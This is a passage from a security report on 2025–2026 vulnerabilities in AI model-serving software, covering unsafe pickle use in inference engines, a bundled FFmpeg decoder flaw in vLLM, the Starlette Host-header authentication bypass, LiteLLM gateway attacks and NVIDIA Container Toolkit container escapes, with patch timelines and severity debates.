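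People who deploy an engine for the first time usually start from an example. They need to open the public interface so that users can reach it. In SGLang's image module, the same address setting also controlled an internal link, so operators who opened the public interface also opened that link, probably without knowing it existed.

### Copied or repeated

The best evidence of copying in 2026 comes from AITER, a library that speeds up models on AMD's GPUs. Averlon's *CVE-2026-49121* describes a flaw in how the library broadcasts messages to processes on other machines. Processes that subscribe to the broadcasts unpickle whatever they receive, as in the flaw that vLLM's maintainers chose not to fix. AITER's file is called shm_broadcast.py, and vLLM's code came from a proposal titled "add shm broadcast". Averlon does not trace the origin, but two teams are unlikely to have chosen both the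 same design and the same name independently. If AITER's developers did copy the file, they, like SGLang's developers, had no fixed original to use.

For LightLLM, by contrast, the evidence favors a repeated mistake over copied code. SGLang acknowledges reusing code from LightLLM as well as from vLLM, so a flaw could have been copied. However, LightLLM's flaw is in a WebSocket link, while SGLang's are mostly in ZeroMQ links and a few loading functions, and copied code usually keeps its messaging system.

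It is harder to tell whether KTransformers and SGLang share code. KTransformers' scheduler and SGLang's image scheduler both use the type of ZeroMQ connection that lets one process serve many clients, and both unpickle what they receive. But that is the usual way to build a scheduler with ZeroMQ, so the similarity is weak evidence of copying. The separate CVE numbers don't settle the question either, because the CVE Program's rules also call for separate numbers when it is unclear whether code is shared.

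LMDeploy and LMCache have a similar flaw that looks more like a misunderstanding than copied code. Both check that a received message has the expected type, but only after pickle has rebuilt the object, which is too late. The developers evidently considered bad input and thought inspecting the object was enough.

The mistake also recurred within SGLang. Orca noted that the two network flaws in the project's March note were in code maintained by different teams, and it counted more than twenty places in the project that used pickle to load data. Some of these could be copies of each other, since developers often start a new module from an old one, but neither Orca nor CERT/CC documents a copied passage. Apart from AITER, the flaws published in 2026 look mostly like the same mistake made independently, unlike the copying from vLLM to SGLang that Oligo found.

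### Which causes have evidence behind them

The best-supported explanation for the recurrence is that new features divide work between processes and machines. SGLang's separate image reading and expert backup, the split serving in LightLLM and LMDeploy, and LMCache's shared cache all needed a new link, and developers had to choose how to serialize the messages on each one. Many of these features were also optional, so fewer people would have run and examined them. However, researchers look for pickle on network links because flaws there receive critical severity scores, so they would have published mainly network flaws even if developers used pickle just as carelessly elsewhere.

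There is also direct evidence that convenience functions contributed to the problem. LMDeploy used the function that pyzmq's maintainers had added a warning to after the Llama Stack case. Orca's researcher attributed pickle's persistence in general to its convenience. The SGLang discussion supports this. Pickle had spared the developers the work of packing tensors when they first built the links, and replacing it later meant changing both ends of each link.

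"Pressure for speed" can mean two things. If it means that safe formats slow the engine down, the SGLang measurements are evidence against it. The delay from zwang86's filter was tiny compared with a trip across the network, which takes around a millisecond, and the reviewer who had asked for the figures agreed that it was negligible. Replacing pickle with msgpack might add more or less delay than the filter, but nobody in the discussion argued that it would be too slow. If speed means the pace of development, the idea is plausible. SGLang releases a new version about every two weeks, and Orca's researcher suggested that teams focused on model performance take the easiest path. But the researcher is an outsider, and no developer in these cases has given haste as the reason.

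The case against code assistants is the weakest. Oligo's suggestion that they repeat common examples is reasonable, and SGLang offers its regular contributors paid access to Cursor, Claude Code or OpenAI Codex. This shows that people use assistants on the project, but not that an assistant wrote any of the flawed lines, and none of the advisories includes that claim. By contrast, a reviewer in the March discussion used Claude to show that an attacker could get around the proposed filter.

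### Why one repair left the others

A CVE describes a particular flaw, and developers usually fix it by changing the affected lines, which suits a mistake that occurs once. SGLang had more than twenty places to change, and in March zwang86 postponed changes to the network links because each component would need its own approach. The developers also added advice against pickle to the contributor guide, which may prevent new instances if people read it but does not remove existing ones.

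The filter that zwang86 withdrew from the network links remained elsewhere in SGLang. On 30 July, CERT/CC published a flaw in the adapter loading that let an attacker get past an incomplete list of forbidden types. In March, in a public discussion about a different part of the code, a reviewer had warned that extending the filter's lists would become a game of cat and mouse.

The move to msgpack also left the old behaviour in place. SGLang has a setting that controls whether its processes exchange pickle, and CERT/CC found in both July notes that it was still on by default. Changing the default could break installations that depend on it, for example where some messages still have no msgpack form. Keeping pickle on avoids that, but protects only operators who have read CERT/CC's advice and changed the setting.

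CERT/CC told operators to make this change by editing one of SGLang's source files. The next installation would overwrite that edit, although operators could presumably set the same variable outside the code. The setting also covers less than its place in the July advice suggests. Its name refers to messages between processes, so it probably would not affect the unsafe loading of weights, and it cannot affect the leaked keys or the weight transfer, which do not depend on pickle. Msgpack would not solve the problem of user-supplied functions either, because that feature is meant to accept and run them, so operators have to switch it off or keep untrusted users away from it.

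It is unclear whether the default has changed since July. By 3 December 2026, SGLang's published settings list referred to a version 1.0 and did not include the pickle setting. The developers may have removed the setting along with pickle, or never documented it. An operator would have to check the installed version's code to find out.

LMDeploy went through the same process on a smaller scale. GCVE records that its developers fixed an unsafe use of Python's pickle format in model file loading in version 0.11.1. Messages between machines continued to use pickle until version 0.16.0. The code that reads files was separate from the code that receives network messages, so a developer could fix the first without opening the second.

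## The video decoder flaw in vLLM

On 2 February 2026 vLLM's maintainers disclosed a critical flaw that was partly in FFmpeg, an open-source collection of tools for reading and converting video and audio. The pickle flaws were in code that the engines' own developers had written or pasted in, whereas FFmpeg reached vLLM through another library. vLLM's developers had chosen OpenCV, a popular image library, to read videos, and OpenCV's Python package comes with its own copy of FFmpeg.

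NVD lists the flaw as CVE-2026-22778, affecting vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1. The entry covers two mistakes: an error message in vLLM that revealed internal details of the running server to outsiders, and a memory error in FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG 2000 images (separately listed as CVE-2025-9951). The memory error let the decoder write past the end of the memory reserved for its data. The decoder is written largely in C, which does not prevent such writes. They may only crash the program, but at worst they let an attacker run code on the machine.

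### Which servers were exposed

The flaw affected only servers running a model that accepts video, according to the vLLM maintainers' advisory, which the security company Mondoo reprints. Attackers needed no account on these servers. vLLM requires no credentials by default, and servers with access keys turned on were still vulnerable, according to the copy of the advisory in GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026).

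Probably only a small share of vLLM servers process video. A Red Hat developer, rdwj (2026), wrote in *Make opencv-python-headless an optional dependency* that most vLLM users serve only text. But vLLM installed OpenCV for everyone, so many machines that never opened a video had the faulty decoder. A scanner that compares version numbers would have reported the critical flaw on those machines too.

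The flaw was scored as more severe in vLLM than in the video decoder. Google, which issued the identifier for the decoder flaw, scored the flaw 7.2 and assumed a difficult attack by someone who already had an account, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2025-9951*. A Red Hat ticket from the day the flaw became public rated it medium. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* gives the vLLM flaw a score of 9.8 and assumes an easy attack that requires no account. The two scores use different versions of CVSS, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the assumptions are. An operator who sorted repairs by score in September 2025 had little reason to hurry over a medium-severity bug in a video library, even though it was half of a critical flaw in the operator's model server.

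There is no record of anyone using either flaw in a real attack. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) shows that CISA assessed the decoder flaw the day after its publication and recorded a proof of concept but no attacks. NVD marks flaws that CISA knows attackers have used, and vLLM's entry had no such mark in August 2026. CVELogic's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026) reports a figure of 0.06 per cent from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance of attackers using a flaw in the next 30 days. This is mildly reassuring, but a failed attempt would look much like a server crashing on a damaged video, and few operators would investigate that.

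### From FFmpeg to Red Hat

FFmpeg's developers fixed the decoder before the flaw was public. *Announce FFmpeg 8.0* (Lynne, 2025), a draft of the release announcement, dates the release to 23 August 2025. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) became public on 9 September and lists every version before 8.0 as affected. By then, anyone who used FFmpeg directly could install a version without the flaw.

vLLM's users had to wait for OpenCV. OpenCV's *Releases* shows one version of the Python package on 4 July 2025 and the next, 4.13.0.90, on 15 January 2026. The project had settled into roughly two releases a year, and it made no extra one for this flaw. vLLM's maintainers had their own fix out by 2 February.

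Companies that build products on vLLM were the last to release a fix. Red Hat, which sells supported open-source software, includes vLLM in AI Inference Server, OpenShift AI and its AI edition of Linux. Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:3461* (2026) announced a repaired AI Inference Server 3.2 on 27 February. The advisory that lists the flaw for the newer 3.3 line, *RHSA 2026:30089* (2026), is dated 25 June. In the meantime, Red Hat had no workaround it considered good enough to recommend.

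| Software | Version with the fix | Date | Days after FFmpeg 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | 8.0 | 23 August 2025 | 0 |
| OpenCV's Python package | 4.13.0.90, though a user's report casts doubt on it | 15 January 2026 | 145 |
| vLLM | 0.14.1 | By 2 February 2026 | 163 |
| Red Hat AI Inference Server 3.2 | 3.2.2 | 27 February 2026 | 188 |
| Red Hat AI Inference Server 3.3 | 3.3.5 | 25 June 2026 | 306 |

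Based on these dates, after the flaw was first repaired, it remained in vLLM for a little over five months and in Red Hat's product for six to ten months. Most of the delay in vLLM came from OpenCV. vLLM's maintainers acted within about two weeks of OpenCV's release, and Red Hat shipped its first repair 25 days after the vLLM disclosure.

Red Hat builds OpenCV itself, so its position in the chain is more complicated than the table suggests. Heimes (2025) opened the ticket *Build OpenCV with ffmpeg support* on 1 April 2025, after vLLM's developers had replaced decord, their previous video library, with OpenCV. That switch is probably why the affected range starts at 0.8.3. The work took until August. For a time, Red Hat also limited its build to OpenCV 4.11.0.86 or older because of a bug in its build tool (Red Hat, *Remove version constraint on opencv-python-headless*). Red Hat's customers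 therefore don't benefit from a new OpenCV package until Red Hat has built its own.

The February advisory covers 40 CVEs and the June one covers 21. Both list vLLM's identifier but not the decoder's, CVE-2025-9951. A customer could not tell from the advisories whether Red Hat had replaced the copy of FFmpeg or only fixed vLLM's part of the flaw.

### A repaired package that may not be repaired

The figure of 145 days for OpenCV may be too low. A user reported on GitHub that the package released on 3 February 2026 (version 4.13.0.92) still contained FFmpeg 5.1, although OpenCV's build files had specified 8.0.1 since 6 January. The user had unpacked the ARM variant and found FFmpeg's libraries with the old version numbers. The user said the other variants had the same problem, and guessed that the build had reused a stored copy of an old build environment. If so, the January package, which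 came out nine days after the change to the build files, could easily have the same fault.

FFmpeg's developers were slow to fix the flaw in version 5.1, if they fixed it at all. The Fedora maintainer Dominik Mierzejewski, in a May 2026 comment on Suckevicz's *Bug 2394111* (2025), wrote that versions 7.1.2 and later had the fix but that 5.1 still seemed affected. Debian, a Linux distribution that maintains its own FFmpeg packages, however, marks its 5.1.8 package as fixed. But the user identified the copy in OpenCV as 5.1.6, and Debian had listed even 5.1.7 as vulnerable in February.

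An operator could thus have installed vLLM 0.14.1 and the newest OpenCV, fixed vLLM's part of the flaw, and still had the faulty decoder. NVD's description would not have helped, because it gives a safe version of vLLM but not of OpenCV or FFmpeg. The next OpenCV package came out on 2 July 2026, more than ten months after FFmpeg 8.0.

The new OpenCV package also failed to start for some operators. It includes a copy of the encryption library OpenSSL, and according to a report Red Hat received, this copy is old (version 1.1.1k) and shuts the program down on systems in FIPS mode. FIPS is a set of US government standards, including rules for encryption software, that many public bodies and their suppliers have to follow. The affected operators could keep the older OpenCV with the critical flaw or install a newer one that crashed. Operators who install FFmpeg and OpenSSL separately can update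 one without the other, but those who use a package containing both get only the combination its builders chose.

In April 2026 rdwj proposed installing OpenCV only for operators who ask for video, which would have avoided both problems for everyone else. One of vLLM's maintainers replied that the project still needed OpenCV. The team had recently made another video library, PyAV, the default, but withdrew it because of its licence. PyAV is a Python wrapper around FFmpeg, so the change would have replaced one copy of FFmpeg with another. The proposal was still open in late May.

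### Why a dependency list misses FFmpeg

OpenCV (2026) declares one dependency, the numerical library NumPy, but notes under licensing that "all wheels ship with FFmpeg". A wheel is a ready-built Python package. A scanner that reads only declared dependencies will therefore go from vLLM to OpenCV to NumPy and miss FFmpeg.

In June 2026, Snyk's *opencv-python vulnerabilities* reported no known vulnerabilities in 4.13.0.92, then the newest version and the one in which the GitHub user had found the old FFmpeg. That user's scanner had found 14 known flaws because it examined the files in a container instead of the list of packages. Tools can therefore detect flaws in bundled libraries, but operators who check only package names can miss them.

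Someone can also publish an advisory under the name of the outer package. In September 2023 Google disclosed a flaw in libwebp, a library for reading WebP images. OpenCV's package also included a copy of libwebp. The package's maintainers published a repaired version on 27 September, about two weeks after the disclosure. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-184* (2023) listed the older packages as vulnerable under OpenCV's own name, so any scanner that detected OpenCV could find the problem. The bundling was the same in both years, so the difference between two weeks and 145 days was mostly due to urgency. Attackers were already using the libwebp flaw when Google disclosed it, and the whole industry was repairing it at once.

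vLLM's operators got a warning under vLLM's name partly by luck. Updating OpenCV would not by itself have earned vLLM a CVE, but the project had also made a mistake in its own code. Without that, there might have been no vLLM entry, and its operators would have had only an entry for FFmpeg, a program that many of them did not know they were running.

Operating-system updates do not reach a bundled copy, and some operating-system releases did not get the fix either. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) recorded a fix for the Linux distribution's 2024 long-term release, but Ubuntu's developers abandoned the fix for the 2018, 2020 and 2022 releases because adapting it to such old code would have been too intrusive.

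### Old media code on a model server

A model that accepts video works on arrays of numbers, so a program first has to decode the video file into separate frames. vLLM does this itself, which lets users send an ordinary file or a link. Decoding on the server was the sensible choice because unpacked frames are many times larger than compressed video, and every user would otherwise have needed a decoder. OpenCV was the obvious package for Python programmers.

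That choice brought in code for many formats that people don't normally send to a chatbot. FFmpeg reads hundreds of formats, and a general-purpose build includes most of them, including JPEG 2000. Ubuntu lists even its 2016 release as vulnerable, which suggests the faulty code is at least ten years old. Desktop programs have used much of FFmpeg for longer than that, but their users usually chose the files they opened, whereas a public model server constantly opens files from strangers.

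New flaws also turn up steadily. In early December 2026 Debian counted 20 open security issues in the FFmpeg package of its current stable release. Most such issues are much less serious than this one (many only crash the program), but they all accumulate in a bundled copy that nobody updates.

FFmpeg runs in vLLM's API server, not in the workers, which helps protect the model weights only if the API server's account cannot read them. Before engines accepted images and video, the API server handled only text and a few settings, which leave much less room for memory errors. Video support added a large amount of C code to the process that first receives untrusted requests.

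### Other programs with the same package

vLLM is the only inference engine that either CVE entry names. The decoder's entry lists FFmpeg alone, and vLLM's lists vLLM and Red Hat's products. Operators of SGLang, TensorRT-LLM or LMDeploy cannot learn from them whether their engine uses the same OpenCV package, and would have to search the installation for FFmpeg's files. Looking at the engine's own list of requirements may not be enough. rdwj found that vLLM would have kept installing OpenCV even after removing it from the list, because an option in mistral_common, a support library for Mistral's models, also requires it. Any engine that uses the library with that option gets OpenCV too.

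The most thorough documented response came from outside model serving. Unstructured, a company whose software extracts text from documents, compiled OpenCV without FFmpeg and used that version in its containers. According to Unstructured's *feat: replace PyPI opencv wheels with ffmpeg-free builds in Dockerfiles*, this removed 14 known flaws, the same number the GitHub user had counted, and text recognition on a real document still worked. A text-only or image-only model server could do the same. A server that accepts video needs a decoder, but it could use one built to support only the few formats its users send.

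## The Starlette authentication flaw

Starlette is the web framework beneath FastAPI, so vLLM's API server and many other Python programs depend on it. In May 2026 its maintainer fixed a flaw, CVE-2026-48710, that let unauthorized users bypass access checks in some of those programs. Starlette is an ordinary dependency, unlike the pasted pickle code or the copy of FFmpeg inside OpenCV, so one release could fix the flaw for everyone.

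X41 D-Sec, a German security company, found the flaw on 27 January 2026 while auditing vLLM's source code. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranges security reviews of open-source projects, managed the audit, and the Alpha-Omega Project sponsored it. According to OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026), named after the flaw's nickname, a senior X41 reviewer found it by manual analysis. In *Poisoning request.url.path in Starlette / FastAPI*, another researcher, nic-lovin, describes reporting the same flaw to Starlette in February.

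X41 D-Sec's *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* (2026) gives the disclosure dates. The company contacted Starlette on 4 February and received a reply the next day. The maintainer proposed a patch on 1 March and released it in Starlette 1.0.1 on 21 May. X41 published its advisory the next day.

### Two readings of one request

A request to a web server contains a path, such as "/admin", and a Host header, which names the site the sender is trying to reach. Starlette used the path to decide which part of the program should handle the request. It also joined the Host value and the path into a full web address, then parsed that address to get the path again. Because Starlette did not check that the Host value was a valid name, a sender could supply a malformed one that made the parsed path differ from the original.

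This mattered because many programs check access in middleware, code that runs on every request before the program handles it. Middleware that checked the rebuilt address might let a request through as one for a public page, while Starlette delivered it to a page for administrators. When rebuilding the address, version 1.0.1 ignores malformed Host values and uses the server's own address instead.

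The flaw arose because the web servers that run Starlette programs passed on the Host header unchecked, Starlette trusted it, and middleware developers assumed that the rebuilt path was safe. InfoQ's *BadHost Vulnerability Exposes AI Agents, Evaluators, and LLM Gateways* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that each component "behaves correctly in isolation". This makes such flaws hard to find by reading one project at a time. InfoQ adds that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in other software, missed this one. The article doesn't say whether anyone had asked the model to examine Starlette together with the programs around it.

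### Which programs were open

A program with Starlette installed was vulnerable only if its own code used the rebuilt address to decide who could do what and the malformed request reached the program intact.

Anyscale hosts applications built with Ray, a system for running Python programs across many machines. Anyscale (2026) told its customers that the flaw did not affect its own check of users' credentials, because that check happens before a request reaches the customer's code. The flaw could defeat only checks customers had written into their own Starlette or FastAPI middleware. Anyscale judged the added risk to be low for a typical application with no such checks, but still recommended the update.

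Many public websites sit behind a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests first and forwards them to the program behind it. Common ones, including nginx, Apache and Cloudflare, reject malformed Host headers by default. A commenter quoted by InfoQ made this point against the more alarming accounts, and it is fair for ordinary websites. But *BadHost*, an account by Secwest, a security group that also publicised the flaw, notes that research teams often run model servers without a proxy on internal networks, where any intruder already inside can reach them.

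Secwest's list of affected software includes FastAPI, vLLM, LiteLLM, Text Generation Inference (another model server) and many of the servers that connect AI agents to outside tools. The list mostly covers software that uses Starlette, and it probably overstates how many programs had a faulty check. X41 found faulty checks in several popular open-source projects, some of which led to remote code execution, but did not name the projects in its advisory.

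### vLLM's separate flaw

The case of vLLM is much clearer because it has its own entry, CVE-2026-48746, which covers the middleware that checks access keys on vLLM's main interface. According to NVD, an outsider could use the interface without the key the operator had set in every version from 0.3.0 up to but not including 0.22.0. The entry became public on 22 June, a month after Starlette's fix.

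The separate number fits the CVE Program's rules, because a program that checks the path Starlette rebuilds has arguably made its own mistake. Starlette also provides the path exactly as the sender requested it, and a check that reads that version is safe. The maintainers of any other program with the same mistake would also have had to request an identifier, and until they did, a search under that program's name would not have found the flaw.

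An operator who updated Starlette but kept an older vLLM was probably protected, because the fixed Starlette no longer gave vLLM a false path. A scanner that checks vLLM's version number would still have reported a critical flaw.

The flaw let outsiders use the model on the operator's GPUs and at the operator's expense, but it did not by itself give them the weights. To get those, they would have needed another weakness behind the key check. An operator might have counted on that check, among other barriers, to keep strangers from reaching such weaknesses.

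### A medium score for a shared part

Starlette's advisory scores the flaw 6.5, or medium severity. Secwest says this "materially understates" the effect on programs built on Starlette and reports that the discoverers consider the flaw critical. OSTIF says the rating "severely understates" the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) gives a vLLM flaw with the same cause a score of 9.1.

Both scores are reasonable for what they measure. Starlette itself only returned a wrong piece of text. It held no secrets and did not control access. The damage depended on what each program did with the text, and ranged from none to an intruder running code. A single score for the library cannot express that range, so whoever chooses it has to assume either a typical program or a badly affected one. FIRST's guidance for libraries, which uses an image converter as an example, favours assuming a reasonably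 bad case, so Starlette's score could have been higher.

X41's advisory scores the flaw at 7, which is high but not critical and only half a point above the score in Starlette's advisory. This is a smaller gap than the public argument suggests. The scores are this close even though X41 used CVSS 4.0, which rates harm to the flawed component separately from harm to the systems that depend on it. X41 entered no harm to Starlette and high harm to the confidentiality and integrity of the dependent systems.

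The Dutch national cyber security centre, NCSC (2026), then repeated the lower score of 6.5 in its own warning. Debian's developers classed the flaw as a "Minor issue" and left it unrepaired in one old release, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-48710*. Starlette's flaw therefore ranked well below vLLM's, although updating Starlette protected more programs than any other step.

### How many projects depend on it

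The most widely repeated figure, more than 400,000 GitHub projects that depend on Starlette, comes from Open Source For You's *Starlette Host Header Flaw Threatens 400,000+ Dependent GitHub Projects*. ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source packages, counted 29,789 dependent repositories in March 2026, less than a tenth as many. The two counts evidently cover different collections or define dependence differently. Neither shows how many of the projects are in use. Reid and colleagues' search for libpng showed that such a count can shrink greatly when dormant projects and forks are excluded.

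Download figures are also a poor guide. InfoQ reports 325 million downloads a week, but ecosyste.ms reports 325 million a month, so InfoQ or its source probably mislabelled the monthly figure. Many of these downloads come from automated systems that reinstall the same packages every time they build a program.

Starlette is very widely used, but the number of servers this flaw exposed is unknown. The flaw must have affected far fewer than 400,000 projects, because a project was exposed only if it also had a faulty check and a direct route for the malformed request.

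### Attacks on LiteLLM gateways

The evidence of harm is stronger for LiteLLM than for any other program named in connection with the flaw. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that connects a company's applications to many AI providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, through one interface. To do this it stores the company's keys for all of them, which makes it attractive to thieves.

Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at one such gateway and published its account on 26 August. The intruders collected provider keys and the gateway's master key, then used a stolen database password to copy more credentials. They also installed software to mine cryptocurrency and left a way to return. Microsoft was highly confident that they had entered through the exposed gateway. It said the evidence was consistent with the use of Starlette's flaw alongside CVE-2026-42271, a flaw in LiteLLM itself, but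 did not confirm that the intruders had used the two together.

On 2 September CISA added the Starlette flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, and gave US federal agencies two weeks to deal with it. GCVE's *CVE-2026-48710* (2026) shows that CISA's references include Microsoft's report and one from Wiz, a cloud security company. CISA's listing may therefore rest on the same inference as Microsoft's report and add little new evidence.

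Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* draws on data from honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers try. Attackers used two LiteLLM flaws to get into the decoys, and some had tools written specifically to find LiteLLM's master key. Wiz also reports that outside researchers had linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that used the Starlette flaw, but CISA's entry for the flaw lists ransomware use as unknown.

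Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, also runs decoys. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports 569 attempts to exploit a flaw in a LiteLLM safety feature. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* says these began within days of the flaw's disclosure on 10 April. LiteLLM's developers had also fixed a flaw in 2024 that let attackers steal keys, but, as with SGLang's pickle links, they repaired one instance of the mistake and left others. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports that most of the requests its decoys received in 2026 used the same trick on parts of the interface that the fix did not cover.

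| LiteLLM flaw | What an attacker could do | Attacks on record |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-6587 | Steal the gateway's keys | More than 2,000 requests to decoys, April to June 2026 |
| CVE-2026-40217 | Run code on the gateway | 569 requests to decoys, 15 April to 24 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Run commands on the gateway | Attacks on decoys, and a break-in that Microsoft tentatively linked to it |
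| CVE-2026-59822 | Reach connected tools without a valid key | Attacks on decoys |
| CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823 | Take over the gateway or steal its provider keys from an ordinary account | None reported |

The last two became widely known in October. Palmer (2026) reports in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* that Check Point, another security company, had found them and that LiteLLM 1.83.9 fixed both.

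Decoys show what attackers try, but not how often they succeed against real companies, and both Wiz and Zenity sell protection against such attacks. Most of the recorded activity also exploited LiteLLM's own flaws, which updating Starlette would not have fixed. The malicious releases of LiteLLM were a separate attack on how the package was distributed. A gateway normally holds keys, not model weights. But if it also passes requests to a company's own inference engine, an intruder on the gateway is inside the network and may be one step from the machines that hold the model.

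### How fast the repair spread

OSTIF published its fuller account of the flaw because operators were slow to update Starlette and researchers kept finding vulnerable services online. It gave no figures. One of its staff blamed the medium score for "poor patch rates" in a discussion that InfoQ quotes. This is plausible, but updates are also delayed because many model servers run from containers with their own copy of Starlette, which doesn't change when the host machine is updated. The Dutch centre also warned that organisations using a product that includes Starlette might have to wait for their supplier to update it.

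Red Hat's records give a rough idea of how long suppliers took to issue repaired builds. GCVE lists the company's repaired builds by number, and the numbers appear to be timestamps. If they are, the first, for Ansible Automation Platform, dates from about 30 May, nine days after Starlette's release. Most of the OpenShift AI builds followed in late June, and the last for Satellite, which manages fleets of Linux machines, came on 31 August, 102 days after Starlette's release.

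Red Hat's 25 June advisory for AI Inference Server 3.3 covered both the Starlette flaw and the FFmpeg video decoder flaw. It came 35 days after Starlette's fix and 306 days after FFmpeg's. This is only one product, but one would expect a shorter delay for Starlette because its fix does not have to wait for someone to rebuild another package around it.

Debian's developers instead added the fix to the older Starlette versions in their two most recent stable releases. A Debian user with version 0.46.1 may therefore be safe, even though a scanner that checks only for version 1.0.1 or later would report the flaw.

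OSTIF's strongest point in favour of sharing is that fixing Starlette itself saved work elsewhere. It says that if the maintainer had declined to change the framework, thousands of projects would have had to secure themselves one by one. The maintainer would have had some justification for declining, since the programs' developers had relied on a value that Starlette never promised was safe. The inference engines with pickle flaws had no shared component where a single repair could be made. The Starlette fix, which came from an audit of one AI program, also protected software for managing ordinary Linux servers. Programs that still read the rebuilt address remain exposed to any similar mistake in future, so Secwest advises their developers to change their own checks as well.

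The projects that relied on Starlette also had to wait for one person, its maintainer Marcelo Trylesinski, to release a fix. He had a proposed patch on 1 March and released it 81 days later, a delay that Secwest criticised. OSTIF was more sympathetic, noting that he was dealing with many other security reports at the time and owed the projects nothing. Trylesinski also maintains Uvicorn, one of the web servers that passed the unchecked Host header to Starlette.

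## The NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaws

Many operators run the API server, the engine and other programs in separate containers, so that an intruder who breaks into one through a component such as Starlette does not automatically reach the others. On a machine with NVIDIA GPUs, this separation depends partly on NVIDIA's software. Since 2024, NVIDIA has disclosed four serious flaws in its Container Toolkit, which connects containers to GPUs. Wiz found the first three.

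### How a container gets a GPU

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, isolates the containers on a machine from one another. It gives each container its own file system, unpacked from a file called an image, and keeps the host's files and other programs out of reach. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it has its own kernel instead of sharing the host's.

A container cannot use a GPU by default. It needs access to the devices that the driver creates on the host and libraries that match the driver's version. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit supplies both each time a container starts. NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which prepares GPU machines in Kubernetes, installs the toolkit, so flaws in the toolkit usually affect both products.

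To do this, part of the toolkit has to run on the host with high privileges and handle files and settings from the image, which a stranger may have made. If the toolkit trusts something in the image that it should not, the image's author can act on the host with the toolkit's privileges, even without a flaw in Linux itself.

### Four flaws in two years

Wiz reported CVE-2024-0132 to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, according to Security Affairs' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw could allow access to the underlying host*. NVIDIA published a bulletin and a fix on 26 September. The flaw was a time-of-check to time-of-use race condition, in which a program checks that something is safe and an attacker changes it before the program uses it. A hostile container image could exploit this to take over the host. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) notes that the flaw affected the toolkit's default configuration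 but not the Container Device Interface (CDI), a newer standard for giving containers access to hardware. INCIBE lists a severity score of 8.3, while CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer emergency team, gives 9.0 in *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024).

NVIDIA's fix in version 1.16.2 was incomplete, as Wiz revealed in February 2025, according to iThome's *容器逃逸*. The remaining flaw became CVE-2025-23359. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), which uses NVIDIA's data, lists every version up to 1.17.3 as affected. Operators who had promptly installed the first fix were therefore still exposed about four and a half months later, and had no reason to suspect it. The flaw could give a container access to all the host's files, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-23359*. On a model server, those files may include the weights.

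The second fix turned off a feature that placed certain CUDA compatibility libraries from the image where programs look for libraries by default. Some applications needed it, so NVIDIA added a setting to restore it, with a warning that doing so removes the protection. SGLang's developers made the opposite choice with pickle.

Wiz reported CVE-2025-23266 on 17 May 2025 through Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays researchers for new flaws, and NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July. Unlike the earlier flaw, this one did not require an attacker to win a race condition. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) classes it as an untrusted search path, meaning a program can load code from a location an outsider controls, and rates the attack as easy. Version 1.17.8 fixed the flaw, and operators who could not update could switch off the faulty component.

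That component handled the compatibility libraries that NVIDIA had started handling differently in February. NVIDIA may have been replacing the feature it had just removed, because, according to the record, versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in CDI mode. CDI had protected operators against both earlier flaws, so those who chose it for that protection were among the first exposed to this one.

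A fourth flaw, CVE-2026-24260, became public on 1 July 2026 and was another time-of-check race. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* gives 1.19.1 as the repaired version.

| Toolkit flaw | Made public | Type | Score | Last affected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | Race condition | 9.0 (CERT-EU), 8.3 (INCIBE) | 1.16.1 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | Race condition | 8.3 | 1.17.3 |
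| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | Untrusted search path | 9.0 | 1.17.7 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | Race condition | 8.3 (Amazon Linux) | 1.19.0 |

Operators often get the toolkit from a Linux distributor, and distributors released fixes at different speeds. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates its repaired package to 20 July, 19 days after the flaw became public. SUSE issued an update covering the 2024 flaw on 16 February 2026, according to Cybersecurity Help's *SUSE update for libnvidia-container* (2026). That was almost 17 months after NVIDIA's first fix, although SUSE may have repaired other packages earlier.

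There is little sign that attackers have used these flaws. CISA recorded a proof of concept for CVE-2025-23359 but no attacks. It had recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-23266 as of the day after publication. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no attacks on the newest flaw as of mid-November 2026.

### Wiz's estimates

Wiz estimated in 2024 that 33 per cent of cloud environments were running vulnerable versions of the toolkit, according to BeyondMachines. For the July 2025 flaw, Çıtak (2025) reports a Wiz estimate of about 37 per cent. Wiz's own account of that flaw, *NVIDIAScape*, gives neither a percentage nor a method and refers only to "thousands of organizations".

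The figures probably come from Wiz's customers, since it sells them software that scans their cloud accounts. If so, they cover only companies that buy such software, and an account with one GPU machine may count as much as one with thousands. Almost every installation is unpatched on the day a flaw becomes public, so the estimates mostly measure how common the toolkit is. They don't show how many machines would run an untrusted container image, which is the condition that matters most.

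### Flaws in the driver

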